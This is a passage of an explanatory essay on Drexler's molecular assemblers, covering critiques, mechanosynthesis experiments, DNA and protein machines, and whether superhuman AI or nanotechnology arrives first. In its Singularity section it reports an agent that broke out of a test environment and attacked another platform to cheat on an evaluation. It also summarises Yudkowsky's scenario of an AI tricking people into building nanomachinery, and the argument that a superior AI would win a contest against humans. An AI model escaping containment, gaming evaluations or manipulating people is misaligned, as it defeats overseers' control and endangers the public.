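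Smalley also made a more general argument in his last letter. The atoms in a reaction can move in many ways at once, so their possible arrangements form a space with many dimensions, and an arm that moves in only a few directions can't steer them through it. The British physicist Richard Jones doubted that Drexler's machines were practical, but he thought this argument would also rule out ordinary chemistry. In a post on his blog, Soft Machines, archived with *If biology is so smart*, he pointed out that nothing steers the molecules in a flask either. They move from one low-energy arrangement to the next by the route that takes the least energy, because the other routes take too much. Holding one molecule on a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong. Jones concluded that a machine doesn't need to control every atom if chemists choose a reaction with one easy route.

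### Thermal motion and sticky surfaces

Jones himself objected more to the machinery than to the chemistry. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he wrote that people picture nanomachines as shrunken versions of large ones, although physics works differently at that size. Water acts like a thick liquid on a very small object, and its molecules constantly knock the object about (Brownian motion). Surfaces attract each other strongly, so a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Cells exploit these effects, using molecules that drift until they meet and stick to the right partner, and motors that work by changing shape. Jones thought engineers should copy these soft machines. He considered rigid ones the approach "least likely to deliver results", though he didn't believe they broke any physical law.

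Drexler had already calculated how far heat would move a rigid arm. Heat typically displaces a springy part from its resting position by √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the part's stiffness, the force needed to push it a given distance. Freitas and Merkle apply the same formula to the walls of an assembler. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would move by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. To limit this movement, Drexler's arm is stout, 30 nanometres thick and 100 nanometres long. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, such an arm should hold its tip in place to within a small fraction of an atom's diameter.

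Collisions with gas molecules would not make an assembler's parts vibrate more on average. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, quotes Drexler's explanation that a molecule hitting a vibrating part is as likely to take energy away as to add it. The average size of the vibration depends only on temperature and stiffness.

Jones accepted the calculation for the arm. But in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, he argued that a steady tip is necessary but not sufficient, because whatever holds the arm also wobbles. When flexible parts are connected end to end, their movements add up. If the mounting were as flexible as the arm, the tip would stray about 40 per cent further. A hundred equally flexible parts in a row would increase the movement tenfold, to more than the distance between bonded atoms. Designers can avoid such long chains, but they have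 to check the flexibility of the whole machine.

Another challenge is that atoms at the surface of a solid often rearrange themselves. Some very small diamond particles grow a skin resembling graphite, so a gear designed on a computer might not keep its shape. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. Extra friction would produce more heat, making unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange. Drexler had only outlined his electric motor. The machinery would also need an extremely good vacuum, but would have to take in raw materials without letting in water or oxygen. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but these are flexible and let some of the wrong ones through. Finding a route to the first machine is a further challenge.

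These objections affect Drexler's and Kurzweil's machines differently. Drexler's nanofactory would keep its moving parts in a sealed vacuum, so thick water and drifting molecules would affect only its intake. Kurzweil's nanobots would be constantly exposed to both in a capillary. Jones didn't claim to have proved either machine impossible. In a comment under his list, he said that if asked to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies.

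### What the 2006 review would not predict

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to determine whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts drift together and form a structure by themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that self-assembly already works for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts, until almost no structures form correctly.

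The committee then went beyond its assignment and considered machines that build by positioning molecules, as Drexler proposed. It found that his arguments used accepted science and that people could calculate how such systems might perform. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which also analysed machines that nobody could yet build. However, the committee said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It also could not say which research would lead to such systems. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it.

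The committee wanted researchers to identify the basic experimental steps that mattered most for the long-term goal and to outline "proof-of-principle" studies of key components, but it did not propose a particular experiment. It thought funding should go to people who could produce demonstrations that tested the abstract models. It neither gave Drexler the endorsement he had hoped for nor confirmed Smalley's "never". The four quantities it named are still a good way to measure progress.

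### Moving and bonding single atoms

The main tool for building with atoms in chosen positions has been the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used one to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so he could slide the atoms across the surface, but they would not have stayed in place if it had warmed up.

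Making strong bonds took longer. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and his colleagues started with two molecules of iodobenzene, a ring of carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached, on a surface at 20 kelvin. They removed the iodine atoms with pulses of electrons, dragged the two rings together with the needle, and joined them with another pulse. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out this kind of reaction, but he noted that the experimenters had needed the electrons as well as the pushing. In 2003 a group at Osaka University used a different probe microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone.

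The needle was a weak point in both experiments because the experimenters did not control the arrangement of atoms at its tip. Two papers from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, describe a way around this. Freitas and Merkle, who had argued for Drexler's ideas for decades, co-wrote both.

### Carbon and silicon in 2026

The Ottawa group inverts the usual microscope setup by mounting the workpiece, a flat patch of silicon, on the moving probe and placing the tools, which are identical molecules, on a surface below it. Each tool has three legs and a cage of atoms like the smallest unit of diamond, except that a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons. Two more carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom. Before a reaction, the operator removes the iodine with a voltage pulse, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive, then switches off the voltage, lowers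 the silicon onto the tool and pulls the silicon away. Each tool works once, like the stapler with a single staple in Drexler's comparison.

When the silicon moves away from the tool, some of the bonds connecting them must break. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that the carbon pair's new bond to the silicon is nearly as strong as its bond to the germanium, at 5.18 electronvolts compared with 5.21. A silicon atom's bonds to the rest of the workpiece are each only about half as strong, but it usually has three of them. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead.

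This is the sticky fingers problem. Blue and colleagues dealt with it by shortening the tool's legs and replacing the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom without leaving its carbon behind in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group changed the workpiece to add carbon reliably. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a site of the right shape. Using the original germanium tool at 4 kelvin, they placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). They repeated the process to make an X from nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also pressed a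 second pair onto one already in place, which produced a chain of four carbon atoms.

The most complex pattern that Cowie and colleagues describe has two such chains side by side, which takes four transfers:

| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other | 27 of 32 | 84% |

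Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance that all four transfers succeed in a row. The group identifies the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and changes in the tool's appearance support these identifications. The evidence is indirect, but several independent checks agree.

These experiments answer much of Smalley's case. Operators used a positioning device in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid, to make chosen bonds at chosen places. They usually got the result they wanted, and did so by changing the tool and the surroundings, as Drexler had said chemists would. Smalley's remark about a short list has held up better, since the reactions add carbon pairs or remove single atoms, and each took careful preparation.

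The low temperatures matter too, mainly because unwanted reactions are much more sensitive to heat than vibration is. In the comments on Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones pointed out that cooling a machine with liquid nitrogen only halves the distance that its parts vibrate. The silicon results at 77 kelvin therefore suggest that thermal vibration would not be a serious obstacle at room temperature. But if a structure can rearrange itself by crossing an energy barrier of half an electronvolt, and makes ten trillion attempts a second, it would last for more than a hundred times the age of the universe at 77 kelvin and rearrange some 40,000 times a second at room temperature. A machine that works in the cold might therefore need different reactions, or different products, to work in a warm room.

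### Softer routes: DNA, synthetic machines and proteins

Most researchers who build with molecules have followed a path closer to the one Jones recommended. Jones was more optimistic about DNA than about hard machines, according to notes of a conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2014). Drexler had also come to favour starting with soft components. Drexler (2015) told a workshop at the US Department of Energy that a positional system needs a varied set of compatible building blocks, machinery that selects where each block binds, few errors and a reasonable speed. The blocks could be whole molecules, which would require much less precision than single atoms.

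DNA is a convenient material for such machinery because strands with matching sequences bind to each other. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology folded a long viral strand into flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using some 200 short strands as staples. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a small assembly line on a surface of folded DNA. A DNA walker passed three stations, each set to either hand over a gold particle or keep it, so the line could make eight different products. In 2018 researchers in Munich made a 25-nanometre DNA arm that swings between positions within milliseconds when an electric field changes.

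These devices move ready-made parts and have little control over the chemistry inside them. They are also imprecise by Drexler's standards. Another Munich group found between 48 and 95 per cent of the short strands in folded DNA in place, depending on their position. DNA is also floppy, so Lewis (2009), in *Productive Nanosystems as a Milestone Toward Geoethical Nanotechnology*, suggests combining DNA frames with proteins, which are between 16 and 160 times as stiff.

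Chemists have also built machines from much smaller molecules. *When will artificial molecular machines start working for us?* (2011) describes molecular switches as "a dime a dozen" but designed molecular machines as rare. Two years later, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made one that imitates a ribosome. A ring slides along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in the order it meets them and joins them into a chain. Adding each amino acid takes about 12 hours, nearly a million times as long as a fast ribosome needs. About 10<sup>18</sup> copies work at once, so together they still produce a few milligrams. But the sequence is built into the thread, so a new product requires a new thread, and each machine works only once. The "molecular assembler" that chemists described in 2020, a cluster of soap-like molecules that helps polymers form, is even less programmable.

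Protein design has progressed furthest, and its history supports Drexler's 1981 argument that engineers could design proteins before they could predict how natural ones fold. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a fold unknown in nature, 17 years before the AI system AlphaFold could predict most natural folds accurately. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2025 his group used neural networks to design from scratch working enzymes that split ester bonds, a multistep reaction that earlier designers had found very hard to reproduce. The same year, a group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a reaction not found in nature, and the best processed about 30 molecules a second.

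Engineers can now get many of the protein parts that Drexler wanted in 1981, but they have not taken his next step, from protein machines to machines that build in ceramic or diamond. In July 2026 the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was enthusiastic about *Engines of Creation* in the 1990s, wrote that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He observed that even people Drexler inspired ended up with projects that were wetter and more dependent on chance. The Ottawa experiments are an exception.

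### The distance to an assembler

Against the quantities that the National Research Council would not predict, the existing machines compare with Drexler's proposal as follows:

| Machine | Reactions | Speed | Errors | Builds its own parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's assembler (proposed) | Many, chosen by a program | A million a second | 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> for the simplest version, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> later | Yes |
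| Ottawa mechanosynthesis, 2026 | Adds carbon pairs, removes silicon or hydrogen atoms | One at a time, with imaging in between | 3 to 16 in 100 when adding carbon, none in 163 when removing silicon | No |
| DNA devices | Few, mostly moving ready-made parts | Milliseconds for an arm to swing | 5 to 52 in 100 short strands missing | No |
| Leigh's ring and thread | Joins amino acids in a fixed order | One in about 12 hours | A single sequence in the product | No |
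| Designed enzymes | Usually one each | About 30 a second for a good one | No comparable figure | No, cells make them |

The error rates in the first row are Drexler's calculations, as Freitas and Merkle report them. If his minimal assembler built each copy by placing its 20 million atoms one at a time, with one error in 10<sup>8</sup> placements, about four copies in five would be perfect. At the 7 per cent error rate for placing a first carbon pair, each copy would contain more than a million errors. Even 163 attempts without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. To show that errors are as rare as one in 10<sup>8</sup>, experimenters would need about 300 million transfers without a failure.

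Correcting mistakes would lower that requirement. Blue and colleagues sometimes found a loose silicon atom left on the surface and removed it with another tool. But correction takes time, and the method is already slow. Cowie and colleagues bring the silicon closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres and take a new image after each one, while Drexler's assembler would complete a million operations per second. Automation and many probes working in parallel could greatly increase output without making any single probe that fast.

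None of the machines in the table can make its own parts, which an assembler must do to multiply. The Ottawa group's tools are made by ordinary chemistry in solution, and the microscope that uses them is a large instrument with a vacuum chamber and a refrigerator. The cage at the centre of each tool has only ten non-hydrogen atoms, compared with 18 in the carbon X. But the cage's atoms must bond to one another in three dimensions, while the X is made of nine separate pairs lying on silicon.

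## Which comes first, nanotechnology or superhuman AI?

As of late 2026, nobody has built an assembler, and the best mechanosynthesis experiments add two carbon atoms at a time. AI has moved much faster. Models write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and people have used them to settle famous open problems in mathematics. The gap matters because either technology could help produce the other.

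If assemblers had come first, they would have made computers so fast and cheap that AI might have followed soon after. If superhuman AI comes first, it might design the assemblers. AI might also transform the world without them, either because ordinary robots and factories are enough or because assemblers turn out to be impractical.

The order would also affect the dangers. If assemblers were already in use, anyone who wrote a working AI program could immediately run it on enormous amounts of hardware, so AI might go from weak to superhuman with little warning. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it would be better for AI to come first. A superhuman AI that people could trust would help them manage the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer. But if people couldn't trust the AI, it might take control of the assemblers too.

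### What Drexler, Vinge and Kurzweil expected

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler leans towards assemblers coming first but doesn't commit to that order. He expected each technology to speed up the other, but he was much surer of assemblers than of human-level AI. His fallback plan for AI, copying the brain, also required molecular machines to map the neurons.

Vinge put superhuman intelligence first. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid". On this view, assemblers are one of many things that superhuman minds might invent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, read Vinge's passage to an audience of economists in October 2026, in a lecture printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026).

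In 2005 Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to come shortly before human-level AI, but by 2024 he expected mature nanotechnology to come after it.

### Faster AI on ordinary chips

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In March 2025 they were about an hour. On a new, harder set of tasks, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

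Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed the most to the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, it would take about 317 years to perform that many. Drexler's sapphire block, running a million times faster than a brain, would take less than three hours. AI companies take weeks or months, using data centers full of conventional chips.

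Nanocomputers were therefore not necessary for AI that outperforms most people at programming and mathematics. *Engines of Creation* allowed for this, since Drexler expected technical AI to begin on ordinary computers. But his fallback plan contributed nothing to the development of this AI.

The result also counts against Vinge's half-joking law that software improves far more slowly than hardware. If Kaplan is right, software has done more than hardware to improve AI.

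Molecular computers would still be useful. Drexler had expected computing to become almost free, but Clark told an Oxford audience in May that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities, and that he expected demand for computers to exceed supply for at least the next few years (*Import AI 458*, 2026). Conventional chips already provide some of the speed that Drexler wanted. When Clark asked an AI system for twenty graphs of progress in AI research, it read a few hundred papers and did in minutes what would have taken him weeks. He estimated that it worked thousands of times faster than he could. That is far short of a million times, and it applies to reading and computing, which don't depend on the speed of physical processes outside the computer.

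Money probably influenced the order too, since AI attracted enormous investment while molecular manufacturing had very little. Drexler complained in his 2006 letter that molecular manufacturing had been a "taboo subject" in the United States for a decade, which he blamed on a misreading of his own book. The order is therefore weak evidence about which of the two was harder to build.

### Announcing the Singularity

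In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity had begun or was about to begin. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said on a podcast in January that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). He called it a point of no return and credited AI's growth to better algorithms, chips and data. A few weeks later, he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

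Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". He was referring to AI agents that were starting to work and to fields of science and mathematics that AI was speeding up. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that in ten years people will realise they are in the foothills now.

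Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By December he had stepped back slightly, saying on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

Clark made the most explicit case. In May he asked himself how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity", and in October he told the economists at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He took the word to mean that AI makes science and technology advance so fast that people struggle to keep up. His evidence included the work on mathematical problems, viruses researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Anthropic's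 researchers were also producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

In most of these statements, "the Singularity" means a process in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. That is close to Good's intelligence explosion, or at least to its opening stage. But Axios points out that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which does not imply a threshold.

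Clark quoted Vinge, but a Singularity in Vinge's sense requires minds greater than human ones to be driving the faster research. The models of 2026 surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, but people still direct them. Clark himself had treated the point where prediction fails as still to come a few months earlier, when he wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that automating AI research from end to end would take the world into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He has guessed that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028.

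Others rejected the announcements outright. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not evidence of a Singularity, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody knows what the term means, and in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he accused Altman of never defining it in an earlier essay on the subject. His complaint is fair, because if the term means "the era that we're in", the claim that we have reached the Singularity can hardly be wrong.

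None of these speakers gave molecular machines any part in bringing about the Singularity. The closest thing to an assembler in Clark's May lecture is his comparison of an AI that builds its successor to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head with no outside technology. Drexler had imagined much the same process in 1986, using atoms instead of software.

Altman did mention nanotechnology in his December interview, as something AI might deliver. He predicted that the next models, given large amounts of computing power and some kind of feedback loop, would invent things previously out of reach. His examples included video games, new chips, space elevators and nanobots. In the edited Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he adds that the order in which such things arrive may be very hard to predict.

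### Could a superhuman AI build the assembler?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky described how an AI might develop molecular nanotechnology. The AI first learns to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the matching DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and mail them in vials. Then it pays or tricks someone into mixing the contents in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that, like a ribosome, can follow outside instructions, perhaps sounds from a loudspeaker next to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could design the proteins.

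The plan follows Drexler's 1981 route from protein to stronger materials, with an AI in place of the engineers. Its first stage has partly come true, since AI now helps design working enzymes, but no one has built a protein machine that builds better machines. This shows that protein design was only one of the obstacles, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about a mind much greater than a human one.

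In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely less on any particular plan. They argue that people can predict that a far better mind would win a contest even if they can't predict its moves, just as a spectator can be sure that a novice will lose to a chess program. Such a mind might develop molecular machinery as one means of winning, but the argument doesn't show that it could build Drexler's dry, rigid machines, or how long that would take.

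The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all AI research. But it argues that the timetable also depends on how difficult the technologies are to build, since a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe however clever the designer. It says forecasters have thought hard about how capable the AI might be, but hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies are.

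Epoch AI proposes to fill this gap by having researchers define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI (how many copies there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control), and then estimate how long development would take. Engineers have done the first step successfully before. Tsiolkovsky published his paper on rockets in 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is the same kind of work, but it doesn't consider a large workforce of AI engineers.

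Epoch AI also argues that even if a superhuman mind is too strange to model, researchers can start by considering a billion AIs that are each only as good as the best human experts. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, researchers would at least have a specific question to answer about what the smarter ones can do that experts can't.

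Experiments are likely to be the main constraint. Exact quantum calculations are practical only for very small groups of atoms, so chemists use approximations, which they check against measurements. For reactions that nobody has run, those measurements don't exist, and thinking harder can't supply them. The first machines would also need slow, human-built equipment like the Ottawa group's microscope.

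One reply is that a better mind would need fewer experiments and could run many of them at once in automated laboratories. It could also choose targets that need only reactions existing methods predict well. Drexler made a broader version of this reply in *The Bypass Principle*, a January 2025 essay on how AI gets around obstacles. He argued that people overestimate barriers because they can see the barrier but not the ways around it. One of his examples was protein design, which had held up progress towards atomically precise devices for decades until AI methods bypassed the older ones.

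Protein design is a good example of a bypass, but it also shows that a bypass may require a lot of experimental data. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over half a century. The 2026 mechanosynthesis papers report several hundred attempts at a handful of reactions. Someone would have to collect more data for an AI to learn from, though automated probes could do this much faster than biologists measured protein structures.

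Building the machines would take time as well. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler expects the path to run from protein engineering through "several additional generations of materials and devices", each of which would help to make the next. If five generations had to fit into Cotra's two years, the AI would have less than five months to design, build and debug each one. That might be possible with good automated laboratories, but nobody has worked through the steps, so her timetable is as much a guess about chemistry as about AI.

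### Fast growth without assemblers

AI may not need molecular machines to change the physical world quickly. Epoch AI cites a public study by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that the system could double in weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year, provided materials and land did not run out. A nanofactory that doubled in an hour would grow far faster, but by the same process of machines making more machines.

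A great increase in wealth is the part of Drexler's breakthrough that depends least on placing atoms. It requires only that machines can do the work of building and running more machines, while cell repair and diamond fibre require molecular precision or something close to it. Even with such machines, laws, mines and construction sites might slow the increase. Altman acknowledged in December that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data is limited.

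### Drexler changes the order

Drexler's views moved in the same direction. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he was still writing mainly about manufacturing, which he now called "atomically precise manufacturing". He ranked it with the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions. He compared it closely to digital electronics because he expected molecular factories to process matter much as computers process information, with vast numbers of tiny, fast, reliable parts.

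In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler questioned the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single machine rewrites itself. He argued that AI could speed up its own development by taking over more and more research tasks, such as writing code, running tests and preparing data. No system would need to have its own goals or modify itself. Together, many specialised services could give developers superhuman ability in every field. The AI companies of 2026 partly fit this description, since their models speed up the development of new models while people choose the goals. But they also sell general-purpose agents, which Drexler had considered an option rather than a necessary stage.

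Drexler has since developed this view in a series of online essays. In one from June 2025, listed in *AI Prospects*, he argues that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role among AI systems. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, written by an admirer, calls "a deep rejection of anthropomorphism" a cornerstone of his thinking. This rejection was already visible in 1986, when he distinguished machines that design things from machines that pass for human. According to his *About the Author*, he is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, where he works on the geopolitics of advanced AI.

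In his essay on protein design, Drexler writes that AI has reopened the path to molecular manufacturing he proposed in 1981, after forty years of disappointing progress. He still expects it to lead to lighter spacecraft, better computers and medical devices that work inside cells. In 1986 he expected assemblers to make AI fast, but he now expects design to be the bottleneck again and writes that "AI will again set the pace".

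Drexler also thinks the outcome depends much less on assemblers than he once believed. He argues that advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects, so "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He was blunter in an earlier version of the essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, which he emailed to subscribers in March 2024. In it, he told readers that for most practical purposes they could ignore the prospects he was about to describe.
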